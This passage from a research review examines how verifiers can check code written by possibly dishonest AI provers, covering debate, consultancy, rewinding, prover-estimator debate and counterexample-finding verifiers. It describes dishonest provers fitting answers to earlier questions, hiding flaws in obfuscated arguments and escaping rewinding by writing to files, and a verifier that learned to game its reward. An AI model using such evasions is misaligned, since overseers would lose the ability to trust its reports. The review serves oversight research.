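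The later paper attributes much of this to the benchmark, BigCodeBench. Some of its tests contradicted the written requirements, so the verifier could accept a program that met the specification and still be marked wrong. An automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks. These problems are one reason the team moved to CodeContests+, and they make the February results weak evidence against debate.

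### When the verifier may ask questions

Elasky and colleagues let the verifier ask questions between rounds in preliminary trials with Qwen3.5-122B. They report that this had no significant effect on accuracy, which they say agrees with Khan and colleagues' findings. They left questions out of the main experiments for simplicity.

This is the study's most direct evidence on questioning, but the paper covers it in one sentence. Neither the main text nor the appendices give the number of problems, the questions asked or the size of the effect. With all 976 problems, the main code comparisons could reliably detect differences of about 3 to 5 points. A trial with a tenth as many problems could reliably detect only differences of roughly 10 to 15 points or more, so it could easily miss a useful improvement.

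Other studies have used consultancy with questions as a baseline, mostly on subjects other than code. Kenton and colleagues told the verifier to ask the consultant probing questions. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the verifier was equally convinced by right and wrong answers, so there was no sign in its verdicts that the questions had exposed errors.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that questioning a consultant could make a verifier less accurate. The consultant, Claude Opus 4.5, argued for either the true or the false version of claims about little-known developments in science and technology. The verifier, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the true version 84% of the time before questioning the consultant and 77% of the time afterward. Its accuracy also fell after debate, from 85% to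 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose after debate, from 85% to 90%, but the researchers did not test it with consultancy.

In another version of the experiment, Carro and colleagues first gave the verifier, Claude Sonnet 4, a true or false belief about the general topic. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. The consultant argued for each side equally often, so it seems to have drawn the verifier away from either starting belief without making the verifier much better at recognizing the truth.

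In defense of questioning, the verifiers in Elasky and colleagues' study had no training in it, while Hammond and Adam-Day had trained theirs. But Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier benefited from a prover's answers even before training. Elasky and colleagues' solvers had no training in persuasion either, so a trained verifier might also face more misleading answers than their verifiers did.

Training the verifier may not be enough to make consultancy work. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes follow-up research that trained the verifier to give well-calibrated verdicts and trained a Llama model to debate. The researchers also added more versions of consultancy, but stronger arguers led to significantly more accurate verdicts only in debate. However, this verifier was trained to judge arguments, and one trained to choose revealing inputs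 and check the solver's answers might do better.

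## Keeping a prover from fitting its answers to earlier questions

A verifier that questions a prover over several rounds also lets the prover fit its later answers to its earlier ones. For example, the invented program `largest_product` returns 0 for [0, 5, 0] when the right result is 5. If the verifier asks for the result, a dishonest prover can claim that the program returns 5. If the verifier then asks which values the program stored, the prover can add a 5 to the list to match that claim. It doesn't need a complete false account of the program, because each new answer only has to fit the few it has already given.

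A prover that can fit its answers to earlier questions weakens any method that looks for contradictions, as Cohen and colleagues' examinations did. The remedy is to have the prover answer each question without seeing the others. It then has to commit to all its false answers in advance, and the verifier can look for where they conflict with each other or with the program.

### Two provers that cannot communicate

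The oldest way to keep a prover from fitting its answers to earlier questions is to add a second prover. In *Multi-prover interactive proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced a model in which a verifier questions two untrusted provers that cannot talk to each other. They wanted proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true, and they showed that two provers make such proofs possible for every problem in NP, without the unproven assumptions about hard computations that cryptography usually needs.

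Police use the same method when they question two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects can agree on a story beforehand, but neither knows what the other has been asked. Two provers could agree to say that `largest_product` stores every single number, and their answers about [0, 5, 0] would match. But they would need a matching answer to every question the verifier might ask, and a good protocol uses questions for which every complete set of false answers contains a contradiction.

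*Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* points out that provers who cannot communicate directly may still be able to coordinate through the verifier. For example, a verifier that asks one prover to comment on the other's answer reveals that answer, so the prover can agree with it.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment, questioning two provers raised accuracy about as much as questioning one.

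### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

Language models can be copied, so a second prover can be a copy of the first from an earlier moment. *Writeup*, a 2020 Alignment Forum post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, bases a rule for debates on this idea. Their experiments at OpenAI used people in place of models. Two debaters argued over a tricky physics question, one of them for a wrong answer, and a non-expert judge had to pick the right answer.

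The dishonest debater often escaped by using ambiguous words. The post illustrates this with prime numbers. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and supports this by claiming that two of them lie between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the total then counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The debater can switch to whichever meaning answers the current objection.

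Under the rule, a debater can ask about any earlier statement by the opponent in up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, restored to the point when it wrote the statement, answers in up to 200 characters. The copy has not been shown the later debate, so it cannot choose the meaning that suits the current dispute. If copies consistently give one meaning, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that this meaning makes false. If their answers conflict, the honest debater shows the judge the conflict.

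A debater can ask about ten copies of its opponent the same question and choose which answer to show. If the opponent gives a damaging answer 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten copies gives it is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. But a sincere prover that misspeaks 5% of the time also has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries. A code reviewer that copied this rule would need to look at all ten answers, or it would reject good programs because of occasional slips.

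Barnes and colleagues say the rule seemed to help in several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figures. Because they could not copy their human debaters, they suggested going back to the earlier point and replaying the debate whenever an answer came as a surprise. They also suggested, but had not tested, having a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answer the question.

In theory, the rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which is believed to be a larger class. Two isolated provers can also prove claims in NEXP.

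### Rewinding a single prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a protocol with one prover and no opponent. *Rewinding* a model means restoring it to an earlier saved state, so that it has no memory of questions asked after that point.

The protocol checks the output of a long computation that consults an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings the verifier cannot see, such as a human expert or a database. In one of the paper's examples, a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. Having an expert read all the records would cost too much, but the expert could answer a few narrow questions.

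In simplified form, the protocol works like this:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and fixes a long message that records every intermediate value and every oracle answer. It doesn't send the message.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks for the symbol at one position in the message.
4. It restores the saved state and asks for the symbol at another position, and continues in this way until it has what it needs.
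5. It uses these pieces to check that the recorded values follow from one another and lead to the claimed output.
6. It picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers and puts the same questions to the oracle. If any answer differs, it rejects.

The full protocol has several rounds, with a saved state for each long message.

After each restore, the prover's reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question. Its replies to all possible questions therefore form one fixed message, as if it had written them down before the questioning began.

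A verifier that checked a few steps sampled from a plain record of a million would probably miss a single false step. The prover therefore has to write its record in an *error-correcting code*, which turns records that differ in one place into messages that differ in many. With some further help from the prover, the verifier can then detect an invalid record by reading only a few symbols.

### What the theorem guarantees

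The main theorem applies only to computations that are *ε-robust*, which means that the output stays the same even if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. For these computations:

- An honest prover always convinces the verifier of a correct output.
- The verifier accepts a wrong output with probability at most 1/3, however much computing power the prover has.
- The verifier asks the oracle about 1/ε questions.
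- After a one-time preparation for each computation, the verifier's running time depends mainly on 1/ε and the length of the input and output, while the honest prover's time grows in proportion to the size of the computation.

The random checks in step 6 rely on robustness, which guarantees that if the claimed output is wrong but the record is otherwise valid, more than a fraction ε of the recorded oracle answers are false. With ε = 0.1, the protocol checks 18 answers, and the chance that it misses every false one is at most 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 15%. In general, the protocol checks enough answers to keep this chance at or below 1/6. The other parts of the protocol can each fail with probability at most 1/12, so the total chance of failure is at most 1/3.

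To reduce the error, the verifier restores the prover to its initial state and runs the protocol again with new random choices. Twenty runs lower the limit to 1/3<sup>20</sup>, about one in 3.5 billion. The error shrinks this fast because the 1/3 limit holds for every wrong output in every run. That is not usually true when a verifier questions a language model.

A second prover could replace rewinding, but it would be a weaker check. The verifier would put all its questions to the first prover, choose one of them at random for the second, and reject if the two answers differed. Guan and colleagues show that if the rewinding protocol asks k questions and falsely accepts with probability at most ε<sub>s</sub>, the limit for the two-prover version is 1 − (1 − ε<sub>s</sub>)/k. With 20 questions and an original limit of 1/3, the new limit is about 97%, and the verifier would have to repeat the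 procedure 33 times to bring it back down to 1/3.

Alternatively, the prover could first send a short cryptographic fingerprint of its message, so that later changes can be detected. Rewinding makes this unnecessary. In one of the paper's experiments, which had no oracle, the prover ran about twice as fast without the fingerprints and the stricter security settings that go with them.

The robustness condition comes from *How to Avoid Debate*, in which Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols without rewinding. If an output depends on every oracle answer being right, a verifier has to check them all and saves no work. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake can overturn has little value. Asking several people and taking the majority answer can make a task more robust. It is not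 yet known which realistic tasks meet the condition.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from only six pixels of an image and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checks whether most of its guesses are for a particular digit. The prover was ordinary software, not a language model.

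The number of views ranged from 2<sup>8</sup> (256) to 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million). At every size, the verifier's median number of oracle queries was between 74 and 80, typically about 76. Running the computation directly takes one query per view. The protocol's limit on the probability of false acceptance was about one in a trillion.

The number of queries stayed the same because robustness did not vary with size. At every size, changing a typical output would have required changing roughly 31% of the answers. When 31% of the recorded answers are false, 77 random checks all miss the false ones less than once in two trillion attempts, whether there are 256 answers or 67 million.

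The time savings were less impressive. The verifier was slower than direct computation below about seven million views, and at the largest size it took about an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. The oracle's answers in this experiment came from a table prepared in advance, so both comparisons would look better with a slow or expensive oracle.

This experiment measured the resources the protocol needs, and the reported runs used honest provers. The researchers chose 50 images for which the computation was fairly robust. They note that the verifier could have estimated the majority on its own by sampling about as many views as it queried in the protocol. The prover is needed only when the computation does more with the oracle's answers than take their majority, such as using them to choose later questions.

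### Applying the idea to a program

A verifier can also use the method for questions in ordinary language, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose a prover has read `largest_product` and its specification. The verifier saves the prover's state and asks which values the list `stored` holds just before the program runs its last line on the input [0, 5, 0]. It then restores the state and asks what the program returns for [0, 5, 0]. The last line returns the largest stored value, so the second answer should be the largest value in the first.

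| Answer about the stored values | Answer about the result | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | The answers agree, and the result violates the specification |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | The answers conflict, so at least one is false |
| 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | Nothing looks wrong, although both answers are false |

A prover might give the middle pair if it traced the code for the first question but answered the second with a correct program's output, as Gu and colleagues' models often did. In a single conversation, the prover could have noticed the conflict and changed its second answer to fit the first.

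The last pair comes from the false trace in the first section. Rewinding doesn't help there, because the restored model will misread the loop in the same way. It probably wouldn't expose the errors that Tan and colleagues' models kept repeating, either. The verifier still has to check the answers against the code.

Randomness can cause the opposite problem, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The theory assumes the saved state includes these random choices. If the software makes new ones after each restore, a sincere but uncertain prover may contradict itself by chance. The conflict in the middle row would then be weaker evidence of dishonesty, but still a good reason to trace the program.

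### Memory outside the saved state

The guarantee fails if a dishonest prover can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't restore. A coding agent, for example, can often write files. It could write down its answer about the stored values, then read it after the rewind and give a matching result. The verifier would have to restore the files, databases and any other services the agent can write to, as well as the model.

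Guan and colleagues suggest running the prover on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire state the verifier can save. Someone who uses a model over the internet can get much the same effect as restoring a saved state by sending the same opening conversation again, but they have to trust the company not to keep any other memory of the exchange.

The paper also assumes that saving and restoring the prover takes no work. The protocol restores the prover before every question about its message, and for a large model, each restore means copying its state.

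### Why rare bugs are hard to catch this way

The verdict on a program with a rare bug is not robust. Suppose a program has 10,000 valid inputs, and an oracle reports whether its output for a given input is right. The program is correct only if all 10,000 outputs are right. If just one is wrong, changing the oracle's answer for that input changes the verdict, so the verifier would have to check every input. The verdict is robust only for programs that fail on many inputs, and a few ordinary tests would usually catch those.

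If a program fails on a share p of its inputs, n random inputs all miss the bug with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The table shows how quickly the number of inputs needed to find the bug grows as p shrinks, and how unlikely 76 inputs are to find it.

| Program fails on | Random inputs needed for a 95% chance of hitting the bug | Chance of hitting it with 76 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 29 | 99.97% |
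| 1 in 100 | 299 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 0.008% |

Even when an input triggers the bug, the verifier still has to recognize that the output is wrong. Asking several experts about the same input, as Chen and colleagues suggest for human judgments, would help with that, but it would not make the failing input more likely to come up.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

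In a debate, an opponent can search for the failing input. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work when one model writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and the first model defends the function by tracing it. The reviewer then disputes a library call in the trace. Eventually the two disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

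This depends on the reviewer knowing where the flaw is. In an *obfuscated argument*, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that the opponent cannot tell which part is false, even if both debaters know that one part must be.

Suppose a program processes 8,192 records and gets one wrong. The reviewer knows this because the grand total is off, but has no quick way to find the faulty record. The dishonest debater claims that both halves of the records are right. The reviewer has to choose one half to dispute, and the debater then splits that half in two. After 13 splits, one record is left. If the reviewer has been guessing, the chance that it is the faulty one is 1 in 8,192, so the judge will almost certainly find that the record is right and side with the dishonest debater. A debater defending a correct program would have made the same claims.

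Questioning earlier copies of the debater doesn't help here, because the debater may not know where the error is either, so its answers about individual records can be sincere and consistent. Barnes and colleagues had already listed this as an unsolved problem, since under their rules an argument counts as correct when the opponent cannot show a flaw in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

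In their own protocol, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover still splits its claim into parts, and the opponent, called the estimator, states how probable each part is. The prover must then choose a part and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither side can find anything wrong, the estimator wins. A prover that has hidden an error where nobody can find it therefore loses, because the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover cannot show which of them is unreasonable. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort.

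However, the protocol also rejects some true claims. A prover can count on winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts barely change the conclusion. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects the definition of stability, because the earlier definition had caused an error in the main theorem.

An example with 100 independent parts shows what the condition excludes:

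| What the conclusion requires | Each part is 99% likely | Each part is 98% likely |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 parts are true | 37% | 13% |
| At least 95 parts are true | 99.9% | 98% |

A claim that a program is correct on every input is like the first row, because a single failure makes it false. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply enough reliable tests that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. This would bring the argument closer to the second row, but a program that fails on one input in 10,000 could easily pass all the tests.

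## Running the code instead of trusting the answer

A verifier that can run the program can test it directly by picking an input and comparing the output with the specification. This is the strongest alternative to cross-examination, because the output doesn't depend on a prover's honesty or skill. The hard part is finding an input that makes the program fail, which language models were bad at until recently.

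*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models can find an input for which a faulty program gives the wrong output. Its benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 incorrect solutions that people submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest site. A model received the problem and the faulty program, and had to write code that generates such an input. The researchers then ran the faulty program and a correct one on that input and compared the outputs. Even the best agents, which could run code while they searched, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the solutions. Judging by contest ratings, the best model could have solved up to 48% of the same problems from scratch.

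Showing the models a correct solution hardly helped. Sinha and colleagues also had each model write a slow, simple solution and compare its outputs with the faulty program's on random inputs. Most models did worse this way. In 86% of the failures, the model's slow solution was wrong, so the model had no reliable outputs to compare against.

Newer models are much better at this. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected human-written programs from the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese contest site where users can attack each other's accepted solutions. Programs in their Easy set fail the site's standard tests, while those in the Hard set passed those tests before another user found a counterexample. In June 2026, every model they tested succeeded on fewer than 60% of the Easy programs and fewer than 50% of the Hard ones in a single attempt. Repeated attempts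 raised the best results above 90%, but the researchers consider this too expensive to be practical at large scale.

By October, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Beyond the Verdict* that GPT-5.5 found counterexamples for 79% of UOJ's Easy programs and 77% of its Hard ones in one attempt, without running any code. REFUTE used different programs, so the exact improvement is unknown. But Xu and colleagues counted only 42 programs in REFUTE with bugs that standard tests miss, so UOJ's Hard set is unlikely to be easier than REFUTE.

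### A verifier that has to produce a failing input

Deng and colleagues also trained a verifier of their own, called Arbiter. It receives a problem and one program, which may be right or wrong. There is no prover to question. Arbiter can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm, and it finishes by submitting three things:

- a verdict, which is either acceptance or a type of failure, such as a wrong answer or exceeding the time limit
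- a diagnosis, which explains the suspected bug in words
- a short program that generates one input on which the program should fail

Arbiter has no access to the official tests or a correct solution. After it submits an input, a separate system checks that the input is legal, then runs the program and a correct solution on it. The researchers use the result for training and scoring, but Arbiter doesn't receive it while working.

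In one case, Arbiter found a bug in a program that had earned full marks on the official tests. The task was to build an array that satisfies given limits on the minimum and maximum of certain stretches. The program used 0 to mean "no minimum recorded here", but 0 is also a legal minimum. Arbiter traced this conflict in the code and submitted a 14-byte input requiring a one-element array with a minimum of 0. The program printed −1, meaning that no such array exists, although [0] is a valid answer.

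### Training on counterexamples

Arbiter started as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 20,000 programs that models had written, 85% of them wrong. It made 16 attempts at each program, and the training favored the attempts that scored better than the others in the group. For a wrong program, the rewards add up as follows:

| Achievement | Reward |
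|---|---|
| Rejecting the program | 0.05 |
| Submitting a generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Generating a legal input | 0.10 |
| Making the program fail on that input | 0.75 |
| Naming the right type of failure | 0.05 |

The model receives a reward of 1 for accepting a correct program. Most of the reward for rejecting a program depends on the counterexample, because a simpler scheme that rewarded only correct verdicts had failed. Under that scheme, the model apparently learned to guess that programs were wrong, as most of its training examples were. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, while its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

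The final scheme has its own bias, toward accepting programs. A verifier that has found no counterexample gets little reward for rejecting, so it does better on average by accepting unless it assigns a probability of roughly 80% or more to the program being wrong. The researchers tried a penalty of 0.5 for each false acceptance but left it out of the final scheme. On harder problems, the penalty raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 78% to 81%, but lowered the share of correct programs that the verifier accepted from 77% to 63%.

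### How well it worked

The researchers tested Arbiter on the two UOJ sets and on USACO-Judge, a new collection of 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. Five models and five people wrote these programs, a third of which are correct. The table shows the percentage of wrong programs for which each verifier found a working counterexample in one attempt. The costs are estimates and cover only the text the model generates.

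| Verifier | Could run code | UOJ, Hard | USACO, hard problems | All programs | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | no | 11 | 22 | 16 | $0.001 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | no | 20 | 37 | 27 | $0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no | 22 | 42 | 31 | $0.013 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | no | 31 | 59 | 43 | $0.020 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | no | 31 | 57 | 43 | $0.095 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | no | 39 | 71 | 52 | $0.074 |
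| GLM-5.2 | no | 57 | 79 | 66 | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 67 | 88 | 76 | $1.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 77 | 92 | 82 | $0.29 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | yes | 31 | 46 | 41 | $0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | yes | 49 | 65 | 58 | $0.030 |
| Arbiter | yes | 51 | 79 | 63 | $0.005 |

Access to a sandbox raised the Qwen model's success rate from 16% to 41%, and training raised it to 63%. GPT-5.5 still did better by reasoning alone, at about 65 times the cost. The researchers did not test GPT-5.5 or Claude with a sandbox.

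Checking code requires accepting correct programs as well as finding counterexamples for wrong ones. On the harder USACO problems, Arbiter accepted about 7% of the wrong programs but failed to accept about a third of the correct ones (calculated from the paper's precision and recall). For GPT-5.5, the figures were about 4% and 20%. Arbiter can reject a program without a working counterexample because it has no correct solution to test its input against.

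Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses and judged 83% correct. In 37 of the 65 incorrect ones, Arbiter reported a bug in a program with full marks and gave no working counterexample. Among programs that compiled, the counterexample worked for 72% of the correct diagnoses that came with one, but for only 10% of the incorrect or empty ones. Running the counterexample is therefore a good way to catch imaginary bugs, but discarding every diagnosis whose counterexample fails would also lose some real ones.

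The diagnosis was more useful for repairing programs than the code that generates the counterexample. The researchers sent Arbiter's verdict back to the solver with one or the other, and the diagnosis led to better scores in ten of twelve comparisons. On the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected score of 385 with Arbiter's feedback and 335 with the contest system's own verdicts. The gold medal threshold was 361. Both methods were limited to 50 official submissions per problem, but they used different amounts of computing power.

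A verifier can also help choose among several programs for the same problem. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trained one to find inputs on which two programs behave differently. This doesn't require a known correct solution, but a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. In one test with 64 programs per problem, choosing at random gave a correct program 66% of the time, this method 74% and Arbiter 83%. A perfect choice would have given 86%. The comparison with Arbiter is approximate because it chose from newly generated programs.

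### When solver and verifier share a false premise

Tests are less useful when the verifier misunderstands the task in the same way as the solver. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Verification Trap* by adding a false sentence to programming tasks. In two of their three collections, HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests) and MBPP, the sentence said that the input sequence was guaranteed to be sorted. The hidden tests for correctness were unchanged and included unsorted lists.

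A model wrote 64 programs for each task. The verifier, which had received the same false sentence, wrote tests and chose the program that passed the most. The table shows the percentage of the verifier's list inputs that were unsorted and could therefore expose a program that relied on the input being sorted.

| Collection | Verifier | Original task | With the false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.6 | 33.9 |
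| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 42.8 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 40.6 | 21.8 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 38.2 | 22.8 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 34.2 | 22.3 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 36.5 | 17.9 |

Adding a true but irrelevant sentence made little difference. With the false sentence, 72% of the 32B model's final choices on HumanEval+ were correct, down from 86%. About half the drop came from tasks where a correct program was available but the verifier chose a wrong one. In one case, the chosen program assumed that every number after the first even number in a list was also even, and none of the verifier's tests included a list that broke this pattern.

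For the 7B model on HumanEval+, going from 5 tests to 30 of the same kind did not change the number of these avoidable errors. Removing the false sentence from the verifier's instructions, while keeping the same 64 programs, reduced their rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the verifier.

The verifiers were instructed to stay within the constraints stated in the task, so when the task said every list was sorted, leaving out unsorted lists was consistent with those instructions. The experiment is therefore about errors in the specification, and it shows less about how often a solver and verifier independently misread a correct one. It also used small, old models.

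A shared error is so damaging because it can affect both parts of a test, the input and the expected output. Suppose the solver and verifier both treat `largest_product` as taking only positive numbers. Neither the verifier's tests nor its questions to a prover will include a list with a zero in it. Or suppose both treat a run as having at least two numbers. The verifier may then test [0, 5, 0], but its expected output will be 0, which is what the faulty program returns, so the test passes. A prover with the same error would also answer 0, and the verifier would accept that answer.

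He and colleagues had some success with a separate reviewer that read each program and looked for assumptions the task did not justify, such as sorted input. For the 7B model on HumanEval+, this raised the share of correct choices from 77.0% to 81.8%, while extra tests raised it only to 78.0%. But the reviewer could also choose from new programs that a model had written from the task without the false sentence. A simple rule that favored these programs reached 81.1% with no review, so the review may have added very little. Writing these programs also requires a version of the task without the false sentence, which someone who believes the sentence wouldn't have.

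### What each method can settle

| What the verifier needs to know | Questioning a prover | Running the program |
|---|---|---|
| What the program does on an input | The answer may be mistaken or dishonest | The run gives the answer |
| Which input to try | An answer can point to one | The input has to come from somewhere else |
| What the right output is | The prover may have misread the task | The run gives no information |
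| What happens when a run is impossible or unsafe | The prover can still answer | The method is unavailable |

The first row is a large advantage for running the code, given the mistakes that even strong models make in tracing.

Choosing the right input matters as much as being able to run the code. If a tester tries `largest_product` on random lists of three whole numbers from 1 to 9, none of the 729 possible lists exposes the bug. If the numbers range from 0 to 9, 54 of the 1,000 lists do. Twenty random lists from the second range would miss the bug about a third of the time. A verifier with information about when the program stores `s` can choose a failing list immediately.

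Determining the right output can also take a lot of work. For USACO-Judge, Deng and colleagues had a correct solution to every problem, which is rarely available for ordinary software. Experienced programmers still had to write a checker for legal inputs to each of the 39 problems, and a custom output checker for the six that allow several right answers.

Sometimes nobody can run the relevant test. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the web browser qutebrowser in which a model left a required feature turned off by default. Only a test of the whole browser would have revealed this, and the benchmark did not run that test, so it counted the change as a success. Other tests take days on expensive machines, or could delete customer records or send real payments. Testing on a copy of the system with invented data is safer, but the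 copy may behave differently from the real system. The verifier can still question the model in all of these cases, but then has to check its answers by reading the code.

### Turning an answer into a test

When a run is possible, a verifier can use questions to choose what to run. In the first section's example, the answer that `largest_product` stores `s` only after multiplying led the verifier to the list [0, 5, 0], for which the right result is 5. Instead of asking for a trace, the verifier can write:

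```python
assert largest_product([0, 5, 0]) == 5
```

In Python, this line raises an error if the comparison is false. The program returns 0, so the check fails and the verifier can reject the program. The same line would also expose the false trace from that example, in which the prover claimed that the program returns 5. The verifier can run this check without knowing whether an answer is true, as long as the answer is specific enough to predict a result.

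Wang and colleagues ran similar checks on a large scale, but tested claims from models' private reasoning instead of answers to questions. The solvers were four open models that had tried to fix issues in real software projects. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted 76,537 factual claims from their reasoning, and a separate agent using the same model tested each claim by inspecting the original code, running tests or searching for a counterexample. At least 9.6% of the claims were false. The agent judged 13.5% of claims about how existing code behaves to be false, compared with 5.5% of claims about what the task required, which suggests that a verifier should test claims about existing code first.

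In one of these runs, Qwen3.8 assumed that Qt, a toolkit for building applications, treats the version numbers 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal. It ran a check that depended on this, the check failed, and it corrected its assumption before finishing the change. Other false claims went uncorrected and caused bugs, and the researchers traced 127 of the 188 failed changes to at least one of them. When they told the model the truth about one such claim just before it submitted its work, it fixed the related bug 89% of the time. This made the whole change pass in only 11.5% of cases, often because other bugs remained.

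A false claim is still weak evidence that the finished program is wrong. Of the successful runs, 96.7% also contained at least one false claim, but they succeeded because the model corrected itself later or because its change didn't depend on the claim. A verifier that finds a false answer should therefore work out which input would make the program fail because of that error, and run the program on that input before rejecting the code.
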